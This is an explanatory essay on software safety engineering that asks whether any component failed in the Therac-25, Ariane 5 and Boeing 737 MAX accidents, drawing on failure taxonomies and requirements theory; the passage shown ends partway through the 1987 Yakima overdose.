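# Did any component fail in the Therac-25, Ariane 5 and 737 MAX accidents?

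## The three accidents and the claim that nothing failed

The Therac-25 radiation overdoses of 1985 to 1987, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are standard cases in teaching software safety. Writers on the subject cite one or another of them for the counterintuitive idea that a machine can kill people or destroy itself even when every part does what its builders specified.

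The idea's best-known advocate is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she distinguishes component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail, from component interaction accidents, which arise from how the parts interact. Engineers have long made machines safer by making their parts more reliable, but Leveson argues that this does nothing to prevent an accident in which no part failed.

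### The accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated cancer patients with an electron beam or X-rays. Fleischman and Crawford's *What Have We Learned from Hard Experience?* recounts that its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, used software in place of costly mechanical interlocks (devices that physically prevent a dangerous action). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six people massive overdoses, and some of them died. Several software errors were found to be directly connected to the overdoses.

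Ariane 5, a European launcher, first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996), the rocket carried two identical units to measure its attitude and movement. Both shut down at almost the same time because their shared software, nearly unchanged from Ariane 4, could not convert a number that was too large. The flight computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

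The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018, and again on 10 March 2019, a false reading from one sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### Who makes the claim, and of which accident

The general claim is easy to find. In a handbook for STPA, a method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe unsafe interactions among components "that have not failed and, in fact, satisfy their requirements". In one of their examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the cars while they were being carried on Washington state ferries, and they stayed on the decks until enough tow trucks arrived.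 The handbook's introduction also discusses a lost Mars lander and airliners that ran off the end of the runway, but none of the three accidents above.

People make the claim most firmly about Ariane 5, and their best evidence comes from the official inquiry. Lions and the board wrote that the supplier of the measuring unit was "only following the specification given to it". That specification required the processor to stop after any exception, an error condition that interrupts the normal run of a program. This requirement led to the switch-off of "two still healthy critical units". Leveson wrote in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that the computers shut themselves down "exactly as they were designed to do".

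Even here, sources describe the loss in different terms. The board also attributed it to a systematic software design error. The official summary of its findings, ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), describes a "simultaneous failure" of the two units. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp list the flight among historical cases of common-mode failure in software, where redundant units are lost together for the same reason. In *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann identified three camps among engineers. One held that inspecting the code would have saved the rocket. Another blamed a fault in the requirements that good software engineering would have caught. The third, which included Le Lann, blamed the engineering of the launcher as a whole.

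For the 737 MAX, the claim is just as firm but much narrower, because it covers only the software. In July 2020 the software engineer Michael Jackson asked, on a mailing list for safety specialists, whether errors in the MCAS code had caused the crashes. Daniels (2020), in *Correctness by Construction*, replied that the software applied a certain amount of nose-down trim above a certain angle, as the programmers had been instructed, and that the problem lay in the system. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, write that the MCAS software "implemented its requirements correctly", but add in the same sentence that those requirements produced full nose-down trim after an angle-of-attack sensor had failed. Since they identify a failed sensor, quoting them for the view that no component failed would be a misreading.

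The Therac-25 is the weakest of the three cases for the claim that nothing failed. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) describes software "flaws" that killed people. She also writes that almost all software-related accidents have come from flawed requirements and hardly any from coding errors, but this is a generalisation about the field rather than a finding about the Therac-25. Jackson (1997) opens *The meaning of requirements* by contrasting accidents in which software may satisfy its specification and still bring disaster with accidents that come from "relatively straightforward programming errors", and he gives the Therac-25 as his example of a programming error.

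Few writers discuss the three accidents together, and fewer still claim that nothing failed in any of them. Wägemann's *Verlässliche Echtzeitsysteme* (2024), a German university lecture on reliable real-time systems, includes all three as famous software errors. Fleischman and Crawford compare the Therac-25 with the 737 MAX to show how much bad engineering the two had in common. The closest thing to this claim about all three is *Software Never Fails*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts. Its writer asked a language model for ten well-known software accidents, got a list that included all three, and argued case by case that the software had not failed. The writer accepts that the angle-of-attack sensor failed on the 737 MAX.

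That ten-out-of-ten result is less impressive than it looks because it follows from the writer's definition of failure. The writer defines a failure as an event in which a thing stops working as designed, and software, being pure design, cannot do that. By this definition no software accident involves a software failure, so any ten accidents on the list would have given the same result. Whether the definition is a good one is a separate question.

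### Three things the claim can mean

These writers agree in their words more than in their meaning. "No component failed" has at least three readings:

- (A) No part broke. Every piece of hardware was physically sound and went on working.
- (B) No part departed from its specification. Each did what its builders had instructions to make it do.
- (C) No single part's fault was enough to cause the loss.

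The phrase about two healthy units on Ariane 5 supports reading A, and the remark about the supplier and its specification supports reading B. Leveson deliberately combines the two readings in her study of spacecraft accidents. She writes that in most cases the components operated according to their specifications, and adds in brackets that this means they did not fail. The blog post uses a definition much closer to A, so it can say that the Therac-25 software did not fail while calling its behaviour a design error from the first day.

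Either A or B can be true while the other is false. A program with a coding mistake has not broken, since nothing in it changed, but it departs from its specification whenever the mistake takes effect, so A is true and B is false. More rarely, A is false and B is true. A buyer may specify a sensor that breaks no more than once in 100,000 hours, and one sensor in the fleet may break without exceeding that rate, so the product still meets its specification.

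Reading C is the easiest to satisfy. An accident can involve two worn-out parts and a coding mistake and still satisfy it, provided that none of them would have caused the loss alone. But given everything else that happened on the day, any contributing fault was "enough", because there would have been no loss without it. To make the reading meaningful, we have to count a part's fault as enough only if the loss would have followed even with every other part meeting its specification and the surroundings as the designers expected.

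Leveson points out that the Therac-25's software flaws were also present in an earlier machine, the Therac-20, whose hardware design kept them from being dangerous. Whether the flaws were enough to cause the Therac-25 overdoses depends on whether the lack of a hardware safeguard counts as a fault. If it is simply part of the new machine's design, the flaws were enough. If it is itself a fault, the accidents needed two faults and reading C holds.

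### When correct parts guarantee a correct whole

Testing reading B on a real accident requires fixed meanings for three words. A component is a part of a system with its own boundary and its own job, such as a sensor, a computer or a program. A requirement is what the whole system must achieve or avoid in the world, such as giving patients the dose the doctor ordered or keeping the aircraft from diving. A specification is a statement of what one component must do, and the component's builders work from it. Engineers often call both "requirements", which causes confusion. When Daniels and Tudor write that MCAS met its requirements, they mean that the software met its specification, not that the aircraft did what Boeing or its passengers required of it.

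Jackson developed this distinction with Pamela Zave. Zave dates their fullest statement of it, the paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", to January 1997. In Jackson's scheme a requirement R describes conditions in the environment, the part of the world where people will see and judge the effects of the machine. A specification S describes only what happens at the interface, where the machine senses something or acts. To get from one to the other the engineer needs a third description, E, of how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. The three must fit together like this:

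E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by logic alone, with no further knowledge of the world. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the formula to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

Jackson's own example is a lift. The requirement is that the car rise to a floor and stop there. Two properties of the environment are given. A sensor at the floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below floor level and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. Under the specification, the controller switches the motor off when the sensor comes on. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. Suppose a heavier car coasts for 10 inches. It will stop 1.75 inches too high, and passengers will trip on the step, although the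 controller has followed its specification exactly.

A specification of this kind lets programmers work without knowing either the requirement or the environment. Jackson considers this its main use, because people who understand lifts and people who understand code can each work on what they know. But a programmer can also deliver a part that conforms perfectly and have no way of seeing that the whole system is dangerous. Fleischman and Crawford think programmers should not accept this, and that the MCAS team had a duty to ask why it was writing code for a dangerous manoeuvre based on readings from one fragile sensor.

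Jackson writes the formula for one machine. Most systems have several components, each with a specification of its own, and the natural extension is:

E, S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ ⊢ R

If this holds, the assumptions in E are true, and every component meets its specification, then the system is guaranteed to meet its requirement. So if the system violated its requirement, at least one of three things must be true: an assumption about the environment was false, a component did not meet its specification, or the specifications were not enough to guarantee the requirement even under those assumptions.

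The formula doesn't cover the possibility that the requirement itself was wrong. A system can satisfy a wrong requirement completely and still do harm. Jackson also allows for this, listing failure to identify the true requirements among the sources of such disasters, along with vague wording and faulty reasoning about the environment.

### A tank that overflows

An invented example helps tell the cases apart. Water runs into a tank at 10 litres a second. When the water reaches a certain level, a sensor must report it within 1 second, and a valve must close within 2 seconds of the report. The tank has room for 25 litres above that level, and it must never overflow.

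If both parts take all the time they are allowed, the water runs for 3 seconds after it reaches the sensor, so another 30 litres arrive and 5 litres end up on the floor. Nothing broke, the sensor and valve both met their specifications, and the inflow was what the designer assumed. But meeting both specifications was not enough to meet the requirement, and multiplying 3 seconds by 10 litres per second at the design stage would have shown this.

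In the next case, the tank has 40 litres of room and the sensor takes 1.5 seconds, which violates its specification. Only 35 litres flow in, so the tank doesn't overflow. A nonconforming part is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss. The table adds three more variations.

| Room above sensor | Inflow per second | Sensor delay | Valve delay | Water arriving | Spilled | What was wrong |
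|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 10 litres | 1 s | 2 s | 30 litres | 5 litres | Specifications did not add up |
| 40 litres | 10 litres | 1.5 s | 2 s | 35 litres | none | Sensor nonconforming, no harm done |
| 40 litres | 15 litres | 1 s | 2 s | 45 litres | 5 litres | Assumption about inflow false |
| 30 litres | 10 litres | 1.5 s | 2 s | 35 litres | 5 litres | Sensor nonconforming |
| 35 litres | 10 litres | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 40 litres | 5 litres | Sensor and valve both nonconforming |

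Reading C fits the bottom row. If only the sensor or only the valve had been slow, 35 litres would have flowed in, which the tank can just hold. It spills only when both are slow. It would be right to say that no single fault was enough to cause the spill, but saying that "no component failed" would badly mislead the owner, who needs to replace both parts.

A system can meet its requirement and still cause damage if the requirement is wrong. For example, the valve might close in time to keep the tank from overflowing, but the water could back up in the supply pipe and flood the room upstairs. The owner should have required that the building stay dry.

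With 25 litres of room, something must change, but the arithmetic doesn't determine what. An engineer could solve the problem with a sensor that reports in half a second, a valve that closes in 1.5 seconds, a sensor mounted lower in the tank, or a weaker inflow. Fitting a faster valve would be a sensible repair, but it wouldn't be evidence that the old valve had failed.

Whether a component failed also depends on how the designer divided up the system. Suppose the buyer had ordered the sensor and valve as one shut-off unit and specified that it stop the flow within 2.5 seconds. The same two devices, with the same delays, would take 3 seconds, so the unit would not meet its specification and an investigator would report that a component had failed.

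The line between a false assumption and specifications that do not add up can move in the same way. If the designer had written down "the tank has at least 30 litres of room above the sensor", the logic would have been sound but the assumption false. In the Ariane 5 project, according to Lions and the board, the partners agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements and specification for its measuring units. One investigator may call the result a false assumption about speed, carried over from Ariane 4, and another may call it a gap between specifications.

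Jackson acknowledges that the boundary between machine and environment is relative. For someone writing the core of an operating system, the other programs on the same computer belong to the environment. In the 737 MAX, it is not obvious that MCAS is a component at all. In an exchange with Daniels (2020), the safety researcher Peter Ladkin noted that Boeing still called MCAS a "function" of a larger system, the speed trim system. Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, draws the system's boundary much more widely. He objects that Daniels and Tudor leave out "latent failures", meaning poor decisions high up in an organisation that do no visible harm until something else goes wrong. If the people who wrote and approved the specifications count as parts of the system, it is hard to find any accident in which no part failed.

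## What counts as a failure, and whether software can have one

Whether a component failed depends on the definition of failure, as well as on where the investigator draws the component's boundary. Engineers use several definitions, and the same misbehaving program has failed under some but not others.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the main definitions in a shared vocabulary for breakdowns that computer scientists began developing in 1980. A system's function is what people intend it to do, as described in its functional specification. Its service is its behaviour as the user perceives it. A failure is "an event that occurs when the delivered service deviates from correct service". An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an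 error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

Suppose a pocket calculator should round its answers to two decimal places, but the programmer wrote code that cuts off the later digits. That mistake in the code is the fault. (The Ariane board and Entropic Thoughts would call it a "design error".) When a shopkeeper divides 1 by 3, the fault stays dormant, because 0.33 is the right answer either way. Dividing 2 by 3 activates it. The calculator now holds 0.66 in memory instead of 0.67, which is an error, and it fails when it displays 0.66. If the shopkeeper switches the calculator off before then, there has been an error but no failure.

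This calculator has failed even though nothing in it has changed since it left the factory. Avižienis and colleagues count a service as failed when it does not comply with the functional specification, but also when the specification did not adequately describe the function. If the specification had told the programmer to cut off the later digits, the program would have conformed to it, and a shopkeeper who needed ordinary rounding would still have got wrong answers. So a component can meet its specification, as reading B requires, and still fail.

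The word "intend" makes this definition hard to apply, because the maker and the buyer of a product may honestly disagree about what it was for, whereas anyone can look up a specification. Whether something failed also depends on where we draw its boundary, as it did with the tank's shut-off unit. The rounding routine can fail without the calculator failing, for instance if a second routine catches the mistake.

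### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts failures by their causes. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from hardware degradation. A systematic failure, according to Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014), is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. An article in the ILO Encyclopaedia lists specification errors among the causes. An ISO report, quoted in the entry *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, distinguishes the two types by probability, since a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once certain conditions hold.

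The calculator that cuts off digits has systematic failures. A calculator with correct code has a random hardware failure if corrosion damages its chip and makes it show 0.66. Both definitions contain the word "failure", so they distinguish types of failure without defining failure itself, and they don't support the idea that software cannot have one.

This classification also has a gap. In the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, Morgan (2018) objected that the definition of random failure seemed incomplete, and gave the example of a few stray photons changing a bit in memory. The memory chip need not have degraded, yet nobody would call the result a design fault. Entropic Thoughts treats a bit changed by a cosmic ray as a clear case of failure.

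Engineers care about the distinction because it determines whether a spare will help. A second calculator of the same model protects a shopkeeper if the first one corrodes, but not if the code cuts off digits. Entropic Thoughts gives the example of a database that has, each year, a 6 percent chance of losing its computer, 1 percent of losing its power supply, 9 percent of losing its network and 4 percent of a software problem that fills the disk with logs, or about 20 percent in all. If failures in the database and a backup were independent, both would fail in 0.2 times 0.2, or 4 percent, of years, which is once in 25 years. But the commands that fill one disk may well fill the other. If they always do, the software problem alone disables both databases in 4 percent of years. The other causes total 16 percent, which squared adds about 2.5 percent, so an engineer should expect to lose both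 databases about once in 15 years.

Lions and the board wrote in the Ariane 5 report that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". In context, the remark is a warning about design practice, not a defence of the software. The board was criticising the habit of designing only for random failures, where the remedy for a unit that stops is an identical spare. It also criticised the view that software is correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended the opposite presumption. Shortly afterwards, it asked for a back-up policy that would "take software failures into account". Its position was that software does fail, but in a different way from machinery, and that engineers need different defences.

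### The argument that software cannot fail

The definition of failure in Entropic Thoughts rules out software failure from the start. The argument behind it has three premises:

1. A failure is an event in which a thing that did what it was designed to do stops doing it.
2. This takes a change in the thing itself, as when a fan blade breaks off or a capacitor starts to bulge.
3. Software is a design, and a design does not wear out, break or alter by itself. If a memory chip corrupts a program, the chip has failed, just as fading ink is a defect of the ink and not of the plan someone drew with it.

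It follows that software never fails, and that any harm it does comes from a fault that was there from the first day.

Avižienis and colleagues share the first premise, that a failure is an event, but they mean a change in the service, which can happen while the thing delivering it stays the same. Daniels and Tudor give an example of this, though they use it for another purpose. A program adds 1 to a counter each time it runs, and the counter has room for 16 binary digits, so it can go no higher than 65,535. The program works 65,535 times, but on the next run the counter returns to zero and the output is wrong, even though no part of the computer is damaged.

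Whether the program stopped doing what it was designed to do depends on what "designed to do" means. If it means whatever the code makes the computer do, a defender of the argument can correctly reply that the program never stopped, because the jump back to zero was in the design all along. If it means what the programmer was trying to achieve, the program did stop. The argument requires the first meaning, but most people who hear that the software "worked as designed" will assume the second.

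Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, explicitly adopt the former meaning. They imagine a program that should multiply two numbers but adds them because someone wrote a plus sign by mistake. In their view, we should judge a copy of this program against addition, which it performs correctly, so it does not malfunction. Dewhurst (2014), in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, likewise argues that a programmer's error cannot make a computer in good physical order miscompute.

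On this view, a program is judged only against its own code, so no program can fall short. But a customer who ordered a multiplication program has a better standard in the specification. If the program gives 8 for 3 and 5 where the specification requires 15, that is a nonconformance, whether or not we call it a failure. The argument therefore does not establish reading B.

### Malfunction or bad design

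Floridi and colleagues have a reason for their position that does not depend on the word "failure". They start with two ways an ordinary artefact can go wrong. An artefact dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. Their example is a car's starter motor that has lost a few teeth and sometimes fails to start the engine. An artefact misfunctions when it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. One camera took good pictures but overheated and could burn the person holding it. A gas oven cooked well but scorched the floor because the manufacturer had not fitted an adequate heat shield.

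We judge that a starter motor dysfunctions by comparing it with others of its type. Copies of a program can't be compared this way, because they all contain the same instructions, and one can do worse than another only if the hardware differs. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program can neither dysfunction nor misfunction. They allow that a program as a whole may misfunction in a loose sense, by comparison with a rival. For example, a word processor misfunctions in this sense if it restarts whenever the user switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, and another word processor does not. Even then, they think the cause is an error in the design or the specification.

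This account works less well when every copy is bad than when only one is. Floridi and colleagues consider a camera model of which every copy fails to take pictures. They say that no single camera would be dysfunctioning, since each is as good as the others, but that one could also say the model dysfunctions compared with cameras in general. If so, one could also say that the program with the plus sign dysfunctions compared with multiplication programs in general, and the verdict depends on which comparison the speaker chooses.

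De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object instead that the argument rests on two hidden assumptions: that engineers completely control a machine's behaviour through the software they write, and that software is a self-contained unit. They reject the first assumption because modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. This objection is more relevant to blame than to failure, because a design can be faulty even if nobody could have found the fault.

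The assumption of self-containedness is more vulnerable. De Haas and Houkes point out that many people and tools take part in creating and running software, so its performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. Floridi and colleagues support their own position with a 2008 update to the online game EVE Online, which used a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file the operating system needed at start-up. Several thousand computers would not start. Floridi and colleagues trace this to the design of the update, which every copy shared. But the file name did harm only because the operating system used it too, so placing the fault in the game is partly a choice. In a short note under the same title, de Haas (2025) writes that questions of what failed, and why, generally have no single clear answer.

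Neither view excuses the manufacturer. If all bad behaviour by software comes from its design, its designers are responsible for all of it. De Haas and Houkes observe that software engineers would then have more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts.

### Whether unchanging code can have a failure rate

If a program always gives the same wrong answer to the same input, it may seem pointless to ask how often it fails. A note in IEC 61508, quoted in *Systematic and random error in systems*, makes a similar point. It says engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic failures, because the events leading to them are hard to predict.

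Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, thinks the word "systematic" has misled people. It means that a fault that has shown up once will do so again under exactly the same conditions. Nobody knows when those conditions will next arise, so users don't experience the fault as systematic. The calculator always cuts off digits, but how often this matters depends on the day's business. A shopkeeper who divides bills among customers will see many wrong answers, while a neighbour who only adds up whole pence will see none.

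Some faults are hardly ever triggered. Littlewood reproduces data on nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each show up about once in 5,000 years of use.

Engineers can also estimate the failure rate of a whole program. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that handles 4,602 test demands without failing. If its true rate were one failure in 1,000 demands, its chance of passing the test would be 0.999 to the power of 4,602, or about 1 percent. The tester can therefore be 99 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, provided that the test demands resemble real ones and that the tester would have noticed any failure. After regulators licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, this kind of testing supported a claim of no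 more than one failure in 1,000 demands for its protection software.

Daniels and Tudor consider most such figures a misuse of statistics. Their counter program would look extremely reliable after 65,535 correct runs, then fail on the next one. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run correctly for 35,040 hours and fail on 29 February 2020. They accept the method only in special cases, such as a simple software interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs.

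The two camps are closer than this suggests, since both can agree that a failure rate belongs to a program in a particular environment and may be worthless in another. Daniels and Tudor read the move from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5 this way. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) insist that the figures hold only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

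The narrow definition of failure is consistent with all of this, because someone who holds it can count the same wrong answers and call them appearances of a design fault. But the statistics do refute the inference that because software never wears out, it needs no estimate of how often it will go wrong.

### Four calculators

The definitions are easiest to compare on cases where nobody disputes the facts, such as these four calculators. The first cuts off digits although its specification requires rounding. The second cuts them off because its specification requires that. The third rounded correctly until its chip corroded. The fourth has an eight-digit limit stated in its manual, and its owner multiplies 20,000 by 6,000. The answer, 120,000,000, has nine digits, so the calculator drops the first and shows 20,000,000.

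In the table, "wrong service" is the test from Avižienis and colleagues, "stopped working" is the test from Entropic Thoughts, and "worse than its type" is what Floridi and colleagues call dysfunction.

| Calculator | Wrong service? | Class in IEC 61508 | Stopped working? | Worse than its type? | Departs from specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code cuts off digits against the specification | Yes | Systematic | No | No | Yes |
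| Specification says to cut off digits | Yes, if buyers were to have rounding | Systematic, on the same condition | No | No | No |
| Chip corrodes | Yes | Random hardware | Yes, the chip | Yes, the device but not its software | Yes, unless it allows for some breakdowns |
| Sum exceeds the stated range | Only if the intended use included such sums | Systematic, on the same condition | No | No | No |

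Only the corroded chip is a failure by every criterion. In the vocabulary that Appicharla takes from the psychologist James Reason, a manager's decision to approve a bad specification or skip a test is also a failure, a latent one, even if nobody ever uses the calculator.

Two engineers can agree about every line of code in a calculator and still disagree about whether it failed. Much of the dispute over the three accidents is likewise about what counts as a failure. Entropic Thoughts denies that the Therac-25's software failed, and Jackson blames a programming error, but the two accounts could still agree on everything that happened inside the machine.

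The calculator with the careless programmer and the one with the bad specification both show 0.66, so the shopkeeper cannot use a definition to tell which one is on the counter. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find the specification that the programmer worked from. Explaining how either calculator reached the shop also requires finding out whether anyone divided 2 by 3 on it before it was sold.

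## Therac-25: coding errors and no written software specification

It is hard to judge whether the Therac-25's software met its specification, because there appears to have been no written one. In 1986 a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read the submission from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), and noted "an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications". Although Ariane 5 had a formal inquiry, Leveson (1995) notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on software safety, that no government held one into the Therac-25 accidents. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* by Leveson and Turner (1993), who pieced it together from lawsuits, letters and FDA files. Their explanation of the Texas overdoses follows a description that AECL wrote for the FDA, and they say it leaves some questions open.

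### One beam and two kinds of treatment

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. For tumours near the skin, it treated patients with the electrons directly, using scanning magnets to spread the beam to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, the beam struck a target that turned it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped flattener evened them out. The flattener absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment.

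The equipment for each mode sat on a turntable, which had to rotate the right set into the beam. A third position held a mirror and a light to show the operator where the beam would land. Nobody expected a beam in this "field-light" position, so it had no chamber for measuring the dose. The basic hazard of a machine with two modes is that it may run at X-ray current while the flattener is out of the beam.

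AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French company. Both were older accelerators with a computer added for convenience, so they could work without it, and they kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of those interlocks. The software moved the turntable and checked that it was in the right place. One person wrote the software over several years in assembly language, starting from the Therac-6 program and borrowing routines from the Therac-20.

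### The 1983 fault tree

In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could combine to cause it. The analysts gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number in AECL's report.

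The fault tree was based on three assumptions. The first was that testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis excluded any that remained. The second was that software does not degrade through wear or copying. The third was that computer errors are caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances, such as alpha particles or electrical noise.

Software does not wear out, as the analysts assumed, but it can do harm in other ways. They also excluded programming errors, so their fault tree covered random failures but no design faults in the code. Even if 10⁻¹¹ was a good estimate of how often the computer's hardware would select the wrong energy, it did not account for errors in the program. Looking back in 2017, Leveson criticised the "widespread belief that software doesn't fail", yet wrote in the same article that "the design itself doesn't fail". The fault tree is an example of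 what can go wrong when engineers take the second statement as support for that belief.

### The microswitch diagnosis

The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, the company's engineers told him it could not.

On 26 July 1985 an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, started a patient's 24th treatment. After five seconds the machine stopped and displayed an error message, "no dose" and "treatment pause". Operators could resume after a pause by pressing P, for "proceed". This operator did so four times, and each time the machine stopped again and showed no dose. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with the machine.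 An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a typical single treatment is about 200. She died of her cancer that November, and the autopsy noted that she would otherwise have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. Three microswitches signalled the turntable's position to the computer, and the company suspected that one of them had briefly failed. Its engineers wired in the error conditions they assumed had occurred and found weaknesses. A single broken connection could make the position signal ambiguous, and a plunger meant to lock the turntable could extend when the turntable was far out of place. They redesigned the signal so that the computer could read the position even if any one switch failed. They also changed the software to check that the turntable was moving when it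 should be.

AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. But AECL wrote in its final report to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". Its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the microswitch had been inconclusive.

Leveson and Turner guess that AECL got its claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude by combining the failure probability of a microswitch, typically 10⁻⁵, with the other interlocks. If the hazard used to require one switch failure and now required two independent ones, its probability would fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰. But this calculation covers only overdoses caused by switch failures. If software caused even a tenth of all overdoses, a perfect switch would make overdoses at most ten times rarer. They could become 100,000 times rarer only if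 switches had caused all but one in 100,000 of them, and AECL had not shown that a switch had caused any.

Others wanted a safeguard that did not depend on this diagnosis. In September 1985 a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position. In November Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one, but AECL did not do so then. The regulator also asked that dose-rate malfunctions force a full reset. Instead, AECL cut the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

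AECL had modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, in early September. That December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff looked for other explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. In February 1986 AECL replied that neither a malfunction of the Therac-25 nor operator error could have produced the injury. It added that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had known about the Hamilton accident for seven months. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, after such a large improvement in safety, the staff "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

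Leveson wrote in 2017 that before every software accident she had studied in 30 years, someone had used a risk calculation to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. Since she studied only accidents, this doesn't tell us how often such calculations are right. In Yakima, though, the risk figure gave the staff a reason to stop suspecting the machine.

### Tyler, 1986: an edit that one task missed

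On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, was entering a prescription for 180 rads of electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then moved the cursor back up, changed the "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen. The display showed "beam ready". She turned the beam on, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54".

Several tasks ran at the same time in the Therac-25's computer and communicated through shared variables, places in memory that any of them could read or change. The programmer had not provided any other way to coordinate them. The error arose as follows:

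1. The operator typed "x" and moved down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The task that handled the keyboard stored the mode and energy in a shared variable two bytes long. It set another shared variable to show that data entry was complete.
2. A routine called Datent read one of the two bytes, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets. This took about 8 seconds.
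3. Within those 8 seconds, the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The keyboard task updated the shared variable.
4. A separate task, called Hand, read the other byte and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. Datent should have learned of the change from a delay routine, which ran several times while the magnets were settling. The delay routine looked for edits only if a certain flag was on, and it turned that flag off at the end of its own first run. It therefore missed any edit made after that.
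6. When the magnets were ready, Datent checked whether data entry was complete. The variable said yes, because it recorded only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point. The program went on to the next phase.

The beam was now set for X-rays, but the turntable was in position for electrons. This mismatch came from a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which task reaches shared data first. The software appears not to have compared the beam settings with the turntable position.

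Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The display showed 6 units out of the 202 requested, because so much radiation had saturated the measuring chambers. The operator took this for an underdose and pressed P. The patient was already getting up to find help when he received a second burst, and he died five months later.

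Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without producing Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none. The hospital resumed using the machine on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

This time the operator remembered what she had typed. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out that the malfunction occurred only when the editing was done quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to cause it at will. The next day an AECL engineer said that he couldn't reproduce it, and he succeeded only after Hager told him to type faster. According to *Medical Devices*, the program had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and standard tests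 would most likely have missed the known errors.

### Yakima, 1987: a counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima overdose, on 17 January 1987, came from a different error. The patient was to receive a total of 86 rads, including 7 from two film exposures to check his position. The operator rotated the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it back for treatment.

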